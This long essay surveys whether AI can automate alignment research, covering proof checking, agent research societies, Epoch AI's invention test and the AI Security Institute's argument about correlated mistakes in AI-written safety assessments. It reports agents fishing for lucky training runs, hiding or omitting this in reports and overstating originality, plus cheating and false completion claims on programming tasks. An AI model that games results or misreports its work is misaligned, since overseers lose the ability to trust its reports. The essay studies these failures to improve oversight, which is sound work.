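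These results count against the idea that AI can only repeat what it has read. They also go beyond the shallow patterns and heavy search that Yudkowsky had in mind in 2021. Some of the proofs combine known ideas in new ways, as much good human work does.

### What a proof check makes possible

OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 in the release are about 9% of them. In mathematics, that is an excellent success rate because the failures do little harm. Within days, Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, had verified complete proofs for 42% of the 372.

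Failures matter much more without such a check. If the 4,000 answers were about alignment, a reviewer who approved 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones would let through about 335 good answers and 181 bad ones, and would have no way to tell them apart.

A proof checker also needs very little human judgment to get started. People have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement of OpenAI's result on the Riemann hypothesis is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition, whereas nobody can define an honest model in nine lines.

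Checks also help an AI while it is working. If a proof depends on a step that the model can't complete, the gap is obvious. An experiment that finds nothing is much more ambiguous, and the agents in the shadow evaluation kept treating weak experiments as proof that an idea had failed. This could explain why similar models can change course in mathematics but not in machine learning, though nobody has tested this directly.

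Agents can notice a bad premise when there is a decisive way to expose it. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a research agent that found a mistake in a published proof about protecting private data. The agent built a counterexample with three items, and a separate test confirmed that the program based on the proof did not provide the promised privacy.

A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and started their own journal. People chose the topics. Most of the studies were about small language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the agents as reliable at checking such results but as having few new insights. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly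 corrected their own claims before publication. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the research was rigorous but less original than human research and still needed human guidance.

### Who chose the problems

People chose the mathematical problems as well. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson's (2026) half-joking recipe for the new kind of mathematics is to find an open problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to write down, paste it into a chatbot and wait an hour or two. The first step relies on somebody's judgment that the problem is worth solving. Anderson, a mathematician himself, counts finding the right definitions among the things researchers used to have to do slowly and by hand.

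We can't judge whether AI is good at posing questions by counting the most-discussed problems. A problem gets on that list only after many people have taken an interest in it and stated it precisely enough for others to work on, so if an AI posed a better question tomorrow, it wouldn't be included.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) describes what he considers his second-best theorem. It takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are in place, and the preliminaries are even easier. The achievement must have been largely in seeing what to set up. An AI given the finished statement might prove it in minutes, but testing it this way would miss most of what made the theorem good.

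The proofs may still help people find better concepts, but someone has to understand them first. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the clever new ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them for many other things. Litt (2026), also a mathematician, imagines in *The End of Mathematics* a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and progress stalls anyway. Litt meant this as a future to avoid, not a prediction.

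Alignment has fewer well-defined problems than mathematics. Researchers don't agree on what it would mean for a superhuman system to be honest, or on which failures matter most. If they could reduce part of alignment to mathematical statements, AI could now probably prove many of them. Researchers would still have to decide whether the statements captured their concerns, because checking a proof wouldn't reveal that it used the wrong definition of honesty.

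### Testing conceptual judgment directly

Very few tests directly measure how well AI handles conceptual questions about alignment. METR's low rating of Mythos 5.1 at judging conceptual arguments is some of the most direct evidence so far. Arcadia's blog post task was somewhat conceptual, but it tested advocacy, because the agents had to argue for a fixed conclusion. An agent could have done it very well without considering whether the conclusion was true.

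A better test is hard to design because people disagree about the answers, which also makes the research hard to automate. Researchers could use old disputes that later evidence settled, such as those over early predictions about how AI systems would deceive people, but models have usually read how those disputes turned out. Researchers could also put a mistake into a sound argument and see whether a model finds it. This would give a clear score, but only for mistakes that people already know how to make and recognise.

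Shadow evaluations could be extended to conceptual work by giving an agent the question behind an unpublished essay and having the essay's author grade its answer. But while reviewers of the two machine-learning papers could point to small datasets and missing comparisons, the author may have little to object to except that the agent reached a different view. Several reviewers who disagree among themselves would be fairer judges. A flaw they all found would be good evidence against the agent's argument, but if each preferred the answer closest to their own, the grades would reflect the reviewers' views more than the quality of the agent's work.

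## Whether alignment research is harder to automate than capabilities research

AI agents do well on research with a clear score and badly on research without one, and capabilities research, like alignment research, includes both kinds. The comparison matters because if AI speeds up capabilities research much more than alignment research, developers will reach dangerous systems with less alignment work done than if AI had helped with neither. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that the two fields have no common unit of progress. The relevant test is whether researchers can align systems of a given ability by the time somebody builds them.

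Some people think alignment and capabilities research are largely the same work, so AI will automate them together. Others expect alignment to lag because its results are harder to judge. A third group thinks the order isn't fixed, since developers could put extra effort into the parts of alignment that would otherwise fall behind. Carlsmith, whose 2025 essay compares the fields in the most detail, finds some truth in all three views.

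### How much of the work is the same

Capabilities research has many clear scores, such as how well a model predicts internet text. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that spent about two days trying to shorten the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, for an improvement of about 11%. Andrej Karpathy, the researcher whose program it was working on, had not found these changes.

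Alignment research also has scored tasks, and there is no sign that they are harder for agents than those in capabilities research. On the faults that Chen and colleagues studied, agents beat the best human ideas within hours.

Besides raising scores, capabilities research involves thinking of hypotheses, choosing between experiments and interpreting data. Carlsmith, who is not a capabilities researcher, thinks this work, like much of alignment research, resembles ordinary science. Alignment experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. That could change if the usual first stage of training caused a problem, because researchers would then have to train many models from scratch.

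Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, argues more strongly for overlap. He thinks an AI needs nearly the same abilities to automate experimental research in either field. Companies are already building agents for capabilities research, so he sees little need for a special effort to automate alignment experiments.

AI companies report that the automation of capabilities research is well under way. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one model handling part of another's training after a fairly vague request. Anthropic says that Claude can do the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. These are the companies' own accounts, and they may become harder for outsiders to check. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities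 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

The overlap also has a drawback, as Leike acknowledged in 2022. If the same agent can do both alignment and capabilities research, its developer could choose to use it for capabilities.

### Epoch AI's test of invention

Most of the successes on scored tasks came from trying many variations on known methods. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a new one (Owen and Bye). It gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, with no internet access, and asked them to develop a new way of training a language model after its initial training. The new method had to beat a strong existing one.

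Epoch compared the two models' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower. When Epoch compared the two methods after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of Sol's gain that was within the task, the figure dropped to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

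Both agents then made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs to get a lucky score, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also overstated how original the methods were.

Access to the human method helped the agents less than one might expect. The paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch was finishing the study. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the human method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but gave up after several experiments went badly, much as agents in the shadow evaluation had abandoned approaches too soon. Fable 5 still fell short when Epoch gave it the paper. The agents therefore had trouble carrying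 out ideas as well as coming up with them.

This was a demanding test based on a single invention. Epoch chose a human method that had worked, and other people had presumably tried ideas that didn't. But Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw a similar limit in a contest to train a small model in as few steps as possible, where the starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 did far better than most of the other models, but none of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and all the ingredients that worked resembled published ones.

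These results mean that a clear score doesn't make an agent inventive at capabilities research. If AI progress depends on new methods as well as careful tuning, people will probably remain a bottleneck for a while, which would give alignment researchers more time. But an agent that can't invent a training method when it has a reliable score is unlikely to do better on an alignment problem without one.

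The score also helped Epoch's staff find out what had happened, because they could discount the lucky runs, adjust for training time and compare the rest with a known result. If an agent had exaggerated how well it understood a model's motives, they would have had much less to check the claim against.

### Problems that industry also has to solve

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that bad research is a problem for capabilities too. Agents already cheat on the kind of programming tasks that AI development depends on. An AI asked to plan the development of a more advanced system might base the plan on its employers' mistaken theories to please them, and the plan would then fail. Such problems slow capabilities research, so companies have a strong reason to fix them.

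The incentive to automate work that is hard to judge quickly extends well beyond AI companies. Such work includes designing products, planning business strategy and finding new approaches to cancer, and whoever automates it will make a lot of money. If developers learn how to get excellent biology research out of AI, Carlsmith thinks the same methods would plausibly also work for experimental alignment research.

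One reader of his essay thought he had underestimated how much conceptual thinking ordinary science needs. The reader had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb their signaling chemicals. Some sources implied about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating the experiments would confirm both numbers, so to make progress, somebody has to suspect that one of the experiments measures something else, such as how quickly the chemical clears the gap between the cells.

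Carlsmith replied that scientists could test this explanation once somebody had thought of it, so it was not conceptual research in his sense. The two agreed that companies would have to make AI good at this kind of thinking if they wanted it to do science at all.

The reader still worried about what an AI might leave out. A researcher can usually check an AI's claim that an analysis is missing an important idea, but can't confirm a claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought capabilities researchers had much the same difficulty, since a company that asks an AI for a better model design can't easily tell what the AI failed to suggest. That is a fair answer about difficulty, but missing a flaw in a safety argument could do far more harm than the lost efficiency from missing a better design.

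Carlsmith makes a similar point about stakes. A company that loses time and money on a failed training run can try again, but it may not get a second attempt if the reasoning meant to prevent a catastrophe is wrong.

The solutions may also come too late. During rapid AI progress, a company might focus on automating capabilities research and leave biology for later. Or it might train models on scored tasks until they could handle unscored ones too. Either way, alignment researchers might not get the methods they need until AI systems are much more powerful. Those systems would also be more likely to scheme, or pursue hidden goals of their own.

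Alignment research has some further disadvantages because the field is young. There are few examples of excellent work to train an AI on and few experts to give it feedback, and those experts disagree about which existing research is good. The biggest difference is the conceptual part of alignment research, because industry has less reason to build AI that does it well. A drug company, for example, doesn't need an AI that reasons well about how future AI systems might fail.

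### Revenue as a final test

Another reader raised a deeper objection to the comparison: particular ideas in capabilities research may be hard to judge, but the results eventually show up in objective measures such as AI revenue or, later, the world's production of chips and electricity. Alignment research is always judged in the end by human opinion, which may be wrong. The reader concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, and that if so, no amount of effort would remove the difference. Carlsmith answered that he thought this very possible.

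*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* explains the difference in terms of how much researchers can learn from safe tests. For example, the most direct test of a drug is to give it to a patient, but a bad drug may kill the patient. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but less informative. Researchers in any field have to trade off safety against informativeness, and some fields allow better compromises than others.

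Suppose a company wants to train an AI to make money. It could reward the AI for profits in a simulated trading account, for profits in a real one, or for raising the value of an entire company by any legal means. Each option gives more direct feedback than the one before and carries more financial and legal risk. But the risk rises gradually, and a reckless company could learn something even from the last option. The argument is that measuring the AI's success is fairly safe, even though the resulting AI might still be misaligned.

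Alignment may have no such middle ground. The direct way to test whether a method works on a superintelligence is to build one and see what it does. The safe alternative is to ask whether the research looks good to people, but optimising for that is a bad idea for the reasons Wentworth gave.

The objection is strongest if AI abilities advance in large jumps. A reader of the note replied that progress has been fast but fairly continuous, with smaller capability gaps between releases as companies release models more often. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can test whether a method still works on it before the stakes rise much further. In the Sonnet 5 trial, one model trained another that was only slightly stronger.

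Taking small steps helps with failures that get worse gradually, but does little to prevent the one Soares described, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough that nobody can stop it. Developers would reach that point more slowly, but they might see nothing unusual on the way.

Revenue is also a partial test of alignment. Customers will stop using a model that invents facts or obeys instructions hidden in a web page, so companies have to deal with those faults. Companies have less reason to fix faults that customers can't see, or that customers like, such as flattery. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to help most with the faults that are easiest to notice, which are also the ones that agents can already work on.

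### Where extra effort would help

Cotton-Barratt thinks the answer depends on which alignment work people want to automate. He distinguishes three types:

- Empirical research designs and runs experiments once people know what they are aiming for.
- Conceptual research works out what to aim for and how to measure it.
- Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned.

Designing benchmarks is usually part of an experimental project, and often the hardest part. Cotton-Barratt still counts it as conceptual work, because he can easily imagine AI automating the rest of the project without automating the benchmark design. That is roughly what happened in the April and August studies, where people supplied the tests and agents did the rest.

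A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a capabilities project takes 100 hours, with 80 spent on experiments and 20 on deciding what to do and what the results mean, while an alignment project splits its 100 hours evenly. As with AI assistants, the work AI can't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go.

| Speed of experiments | Speed-up of capabilities project | Speed-up of alignment project | Alignment project if AI also halves the conceptual hours |
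|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 times faster | 4.8 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

After a certain point, better experimental agents barely speed up the alignment project, and the capabilities project pulls further ahead. Halving the hours of conceptual work helps alignment much more. This supports Cotton-Barratt's priorities, provided that alignment contains more conceptual work than capabilities research does. But the benefit shrinks if capabilities researchers can use the same tools. If AI also halved their 20 hours of conceptual work, their project would go 5.6 times as fast in the top row, compared with 3.3 times for alignment.

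Cotton-Barratt suggests several ways to automate conceptual research. Developers could collect examples of good conceptual work to train models on, extract more information from the examples they already have, and build software that gets better reasoning out of existing models. They could also create benchmarks, which would give capabilities researchers, human or automated, a target to work towards. Even a good idea for a benchmark would be useful. He accepts that AI with these skills could also contribute to dangerous technologies, but thinks the effort is probably worthwhile.

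A benchmark for conceptual research is hard to build because somebody has to decide which answers are good, which is the problem the benchmark is meant to solve. Carlsmith suggests practising on questions whose answers can be checked. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other specialities to reproduce those results with the model's help. If a method of questioning the model leads the physicists to the right answer on a subject they can't judge themselves, it might also help alignment researchers. For forecasting, researchers could build a simple simulated society, have an AI predict its future, and then run the simulation to check the prediction.

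Carlsmith also proposes studying the AI that does the research instead of only checking what it produces. Suppose people can judge answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and see whether it remains reliable at level 2, which is some evidence about whether it would be reliable at level 3. An AI trying to deceive them could make this evidence misleading.

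These are all experiments, so the agents that companies are already building could run many of them. Carlsmith's main reason for hope is that automated experimental research would arrive first and help people learn how to judge conceptual research. He is also cautiously optimistic that building an AI able to do conceptual alignment research won't require a conceptual breakthrough, just as developers can build an AI that does physics without doing much physics themselves.

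The plan depends on lessons from string theory carrying over to questions about future AI, where experts don't agree on the answers even afterwards. It also depends on people choosing informative experiments, which is the conceptual work that Cotton-Barratt expects to fall behind. Still, it is a better plan than waiting for industry to solve the problem, because researchers can start now and will see early whether the methods work in the easier fields.

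Cotton-Barratt compares direct work to engineering and empirical research to science. In direct work, an AI might inspect training data for bad lessons or supervise another model while it trains. In the most ambitious version, a model that already cares somewhat about being aligned would help choose its own training and gradually improve. This would apply the AI's full ability to the problem, but developers would find it hard to be sure that the model started with good enough aims.

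### Computing power and time

Companies would have to fund all this work from budgets they mostly spend on other things. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. One per cent of that would pay for more than 5,000 small-model projects like the April experiment, which cost about $18,000. Testing the results on the largest models costs much more, and alignment researchers need that testing most after the failure on Sonnet 4.

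One critic of these plans doubts that companies would switch most of their human-level AI to alignment research. Companies already employ many human researchers and assign only a small minority of them to alignment. The critic argues that if companies thought most human-level AI should work on alignment, they would assign most of their human researchers to it today. Their usual excuse for not doing so is competition, and a company whose closest rival is a few months behind will still have that excuse when its AI reaches human level.

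One reply to this criticism was that the share spent on alignment may not have to rise. If a company keeps spending 5% of its resources on alignment, its alignment researchers will benefit from better AI along with everyone else. Capabilities research may also run short of computing power sooner, since its experiments tend to be larger. This reply works if AI helps the two fields about equally. In the example above, AI helps capabilities research more, so alignment would fall behind at a company that kept its budget shares fixed.

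Christiano has predicted that developers will put between 5% and 50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how serious the risks look. A more pessimistic opponent in the same debate expected 1% to 5%, and thought it would be hard to turn extra money into useful research. OpenAI's experience with Superalignment supports the pessimistic view, at least about whether developers keep their promises, since by Leike's account the team did not always get the computing power it needed.

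Money can't fully replace time, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Carlsmith thinks a company would take an extreme risk by trying to rush through a great deal of automated alignment research while AI was improving explosively, even if the research was good. He therefore wants developers to be able to slow down as well. If capabilities research were moving twice as fast as alignment research, as in the top row of the table, a company could keep the two level by running its capabilities work half the time.

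A company that did this alone would soon lose its lead. Christiano expected concern about AI to cause a delay of three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in a typical scenario that goes badly. The reader who raised the objection about revenue thought that the developers least worried about the risk would always push ahead as fast as they could, and that only laws or social pressure could stop them. Carlsmith agreed that laws and social pressure would probably both be important, even if automating alignment research succeeds.

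## The AI Security Institute's objection: convincing safety assessments that are wrong

Even if companies gave alignment research enough time and money, someone would still have to decide when a new AI system was safe to release. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that research agents could lead people to get this decision badly wrong, even if the agents were not trying to mislead anyone.

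They are concerned about research that looks convincing but contains unnoticed mistakes, and that leads a developer to release a badly misaligned system. They set aside deliberate sabotage by AI, as well as cases where people and agents can't find a way to align a new system and know they have failed.

### Each generation helps to assess the next

Bowkis and colleagues model a plan much like those of Leike and Carlsmith. In the plan, AI developers build a series of agents, each more capable than the last. People first have to establish that Agent 0 isn't scheming. Copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on aligning Agent 1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate based on all the evidence of how likely it is that Agent 1 isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer releases Agent 1, and it joins the work on Agent 2. The hope is that each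 step is small enough for the current agents to handle.

The estimate has to be calibrated as well as high. If a developer rates many systems 99% likely to be safe, about 99 in 100 of them should turn out to be safe.

Companies already write assessments of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. An internal team and METR each reviewed the report. An assessment can also be much less formal, such as one manager's judgment after reading some test results.

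Early in the plan, people set the targets and put the assessment together, while agents run experiments and look for bad behaviour. Even then, agents make many small decisions that nobody scores. An agent testing a model chooses which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

Later, agents also invent the measures of alignment and write the assessments. People act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants. If an agent invents a measure with a hidden flaw, the flaw affects all the research that uses the measure.

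### Judging what an indirect test shows

Bowkis and colleagues call a task hard to supervise if it has no clear criteria for success and human judgment about it is systematically flawed. A lack of clear criteria isn't enough by itself. For example, it is hard to write down what makes something a picture of a bus, but people easily recognise buses in pictures, so they can train an AI to recognise them too.

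One task that is hard to supervise is judging from indirect tests how an AI would behave when it could cause serious harm. Nobody can safely give a very capable AI that chance, so researchers test its honesty in harmless settings, look for warning signs inside the network, or experiment on weaker models that they have deliberately given a fault.

Chen and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem when their best method for reducing deception did much better on the benchmarks than in the Petri audit. They noticed because they had two tests to compare. But the audit is also an indirect test, and for an AI much more capable than people, no safe test could settle whether the method had worked.

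### Ten papers and one assumption

The other task is combining the evidence. Suppose people initially think a new system is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Ten papers examine it, and each reports a result that is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the system is safe by three. All ten multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which makes the system more than 99.99% likely to be safe.

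Now suppose that all ten results depend on a single assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a theory that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to play, and that this character explains the model's behaviour. If the assumption determines every paper's result, anyone who has read one paper could predict the results of the other nine. The ten papers together provide only as much evidence as one, and the system is 75% likely to be safe.

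Most real evidence lies somewhere between these extremes. Let *q* be the chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and suppose that if it is, every paper will look favourable whether or not the system is safe. If the assumption is right, a safe system always gives a favourable result and an unsafe one does so a third of the time. After *n* favourable papers, the odds that the system is safe are

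1 / (*q* + (1 − *q*)/3ⁿ)

| Favourable papers | All independent | 10% chance that a shared assumption is wrong | All repeat one finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 71% | 75% |
| 3 | 96% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 91% | 75% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 91% | 75% |

Ninety more papers make no difference to the figure in the third column, because none of them tests the assumption. A single study that cut the doubt about that assumption from 10% to 1% would raise the figure to 99%. A developer who treated the ten papers as independent would estimate the risk at about 1 in 59,000 when it was 1 in 11, even though every paper had reported its result correctly.

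Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same tool to look inside a model. Others are hidden, and some start to matter only when a new model gains an ability that earlier research had ruled out. A reader of the paper compared this to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had used data from years when house prices only rose to estimate how likely mortgages were to fail together. Each calculation looked sound, but they all turned out to be wrong at the same time when prices fell.

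A similar dependence appears in Anthropic's risk report on its models up to July 2026. Many of its conclusions treat the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence of low risk. This is good evidence only if the company is right that its models probably can't misbehave unnoticed.

People also write weak assessments without any help from AI. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, it said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the company's report. Its own tests reassured it, as did the lack of public reports, in the months after release, that the model had automated any important field. An outside reviewer can therefore catch a badly supported assessment. But some of METR's evidence came from after the release, and a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous system doesn't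 have that kind of evidence.

### Why the mistakes may be harder to find than human ones

Human research also contains hidden mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in research done by AI may be harder to find. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

| Reason | How it could hide a mistake | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training for human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the rest | Measured on simpler tasks |
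| Correlated research | Agents with similar training make the same mistakes | Measured on simpler tasks |
| Volume | Reviewers have too much to read and too many connections to trace | Seen in some projects |
| Alien mistakes | Agents make mistakes that no person would think to look for | Mostly conjecture |
| Arguments people can't follow | A solution may depend on ideas beyond human understanding | Conjecture about future systems |

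The best evidence on optimisation pressure comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which compared models before and after training on human feedback. The training made people approve of the answers more, but didn't necessarily make them more correct. People's error rate in judging the answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on one set of questions and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks. The models are old, and the tasks were much simpler than alignment research. The effect isn't inevitable, since a model trained with a better reward misled people far less often, but nobody knows how to provide such a reward for tasks that are hard to supervise.

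*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives more evidence that models share mistakes. It compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. A developer who relied on disagreement between two models as a warning sign would therefore miss many cases where both were wrong.

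Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it got wrong. Under the staged plan, an older agent often judges a newer one, so the older agent might reject good work as well as miss mistakes.

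The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and harder questions didn't seem to be the main cause. Using a different type of AI may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with cheaper models made for grading, and found that both types tended to make mistakes on the same cases. The language models also made nearly all of one grading model's confident mistakes, even when set to reason for longer. The study covered only two grading models, and some of the apparent mistakes may reflect disagreement among the human graders.

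These studies mostly compare models with chance, but Bowkis and colleagues claim that AI research is more correlated than human research. Human research is correlated too, because researchers read the same papers and follow the same fashions. Kim and colleagues cite one direct comparison, on creative tasks, which found that language models' responses were much more alike than people's. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for alignment research.

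Volume is already a problem in some fields, as Gusev and Bernal Neira found when they tried to review their agents' work. The number of pairs of papers that might share an assumption grows faster than the number of papers, from 45 pairs among ten papers to nearly half a million among a thousand. A developer could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but would then depend on the agent's judgment.

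Bowkis and colleagues imagine an alien mistake in which an agent gives a test file a name that reveals the file's purpose to the model being tested. A person would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not think to check for it. But a strange mistake could also be easier to notice. And if AI mistakes are often unlike human ones, people and AI checking the same work should miss fewer mistakes than either would alone.

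People still seem able to understand every alignment argument made so far, though Arcadia's researchers struggled to read reports that their agents wrote. Most mistakes by current agents are still fairly easy to catch, but they are common on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

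### Why trial and error may not correct them

Scientists have often shared mistaken beliefs for long periods. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, though they had little evidence for it. An experiment in 1887 failed to detect it, and Einstein's 1905 theory made it unnecessary. Physicists could correct the mistake because they could keep testing the idea, and a failed test did no harm. In fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, mistakes tend to last longer.

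Bowkis and colleagues think alignment lacks safe tests of this sort when they matter most. If an assessment is too optimistic, the developer may first learn this from the behaviour of a system it has already released. They conclude that agents will have to do the hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time.

That conclusion is too strong for most of the research done before a release. Researchers correct many alignment ideas by experimenting on weak models, as they did when the weak-to-strong method failed on Claude Sonnet 4. Leike expects AI to take over research gradually, which would let developers adjust their safeguards as they go. He reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude went from writing little of his team's research code at the start of 2025 to writing almost all of it. But he accepts that tasks needing research taste could become the bottleneck, and gradual change helps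 only with mistakes that have visible effects while the stakes are still low.

### Would people simply trust AI research less?

One reader of the paper thought people would anticipate the problem. Knowing that some of the AI's work was bad, but not which parts, they would give all of it less weight. A million AI papers might then persuade them only as much as a few thousand human ones. The main harm would be lost productivity, and the risk of false confidence would be lower than Bowkis and colleagues suggest.

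This is a reasonable prediction about careful people, but discounting each paper separately doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. Suppose a cautious reader lets each AI paper multiply the odds of safety by 1.1 instead of three. Ten papers then raise an even chance of safety only to 72%, but a hundred raise it to 99.99%. The reader has to limit how much all the papers together can count, and the right limit depends on how likely their shared assumptions are to be wrong.

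Leike gave a different answer when a commenter on his essay asked about correlated mistakes. He expected a period in which AI did more and more of the research while people still checked the important results. People could then notice the mistakes that models shared and instruct the models to avoid them. He also thought that most of the small judgment calls in a project don't matter much. This answer works for mistakes that people can recognise, but Bowkis and colleagues worry most about mistakes that people would miss.

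### Judging the researcher as well as the research

Carlsmith points out that people rarely judge work only by examining it. Someone who wants to know whether a physics textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, but can also look at the authors' reputations and how the publisher checked the book. He calls the first approach output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused.

People usually judge a claim by both its content and what they know about its source. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems unable to invent such a story. If the suspect were far cleverer, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Researchers reading a colleague's paper also usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer, but they have less reason to think this about an AI.

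One way to judge the process is to test agents on tasks that people can check, as Carlsmith suggests. Another is to use tools that partly show how the agents reason. Both could make up for some of what people miss when they read the research. But the papers then share another assumption, that the agent is reliable. If the same agent produced all ten papers and people were wrong to trust it, all ten would be in doubt.

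### Using experiments to improve the checking of arguments

Carlsmith agrees that assessing a system's safety is partly conceptual research, because somebody has to fit different kinds of evidence together. He hopes agents doing experimental research can find better ways to check the conceptual part.

For example, researchers could have one AI argue for the true answer to a question and another for a false one, then see whether a person who doesn't know the subject ends up believing the truth. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether those people catch the mistakes with help from AI. Philosophers disagree about the big questions, but they agree more often on whether a particular objection is good, so some of these experiments would have usable answers. Agents could run many such experiments and suggest new checking methods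 to test.

The experiments would show which methods work when somebody knows the answer. This would again be indirect evidence, and people would still have to judge whether those methods also work on a safety assessment. But the experiments could rule out bad methods, because people shouldn't rely on a method to find unknown mistakes if it can't help them find ones the experimenters planted.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes testing safety researchers in a similar way, by giving them faulty work or a faulty model without telling them and seeing whether they notice. If they miss simple flaws, they will probably miss subtle ones. Its author now thinks the proposal mostly doesn't work in its current form, and says the closest anyone has come to such a test is the hidden-goal game that Marks and colleagues ran. But the teams in that game knew they were looking for something.

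### Learning from easier tasks

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make agents good at hard-to-supervise tasks, and problems with both. One is to train agents on related tasks that people can score and hope the skill carries over. Suppose a developer wants an agent that can design experiments to test whether a model is honest. Nobody can reliably score such designs, so the developer trains the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent might learn a lot about why models behave as they do, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, it may only learn to predict misleading results.

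AI's success at writing doesn't show that this approach will work. Writing has no exact score, but people can usually tell whether a text is good, so developers can train models on it directly. To trust an agent on a task nobody can score, developers would need either a theory that predicts how its skills carry over or a better way to check its work.

### Breaking the assessment into smaller questions

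The other approach is scalable oversight, which often breaks a hard question into smaller, easier ones. Some of these would still be hard. For example, experts could easily disagree about how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a new and much larger one. Breaking up the question still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

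Putting the answers back together may be harder. In a debate, two AIs can break an argument into steps, and the conclusion fails if either AI finds a false step. In the example of the ten papers, the mistake is treating the papers as independent, even though none of them is false. Existing methods have no good way to deal with this kind of mistake. A debater could point out the shared assumption only if it had noticed it, and two debaters with similar training might both overlook it.

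Bowkis and colleagues present these as open problems and suggest ways to work on them. Agents could forecast sets of related events, which would show whether they can combine connected evidence. Non-experts could use AI to tackle questions that are hard for them but easy for an expert to grade. Agents could also replace many papers with a few new studies designed to capture what the papers had shown. To test the new studies, researchers would see how well another agent could use them to predict the original papers' conclusions. People could check a few studies much more thoroughly, but if the original research relied on a bad assumption, the new studies probably would too.

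### Critics of the whole chain

Some critics think the staged plan would fail even if researchers made progress on these problems. One argues that because progress is harder to verify in alignment than in capabilities, the chain of models will eventually reach one that can build its successor but can't align it. Chen and colleagues have a milder worry. They expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities, because the harder failures may appear only over days of work.

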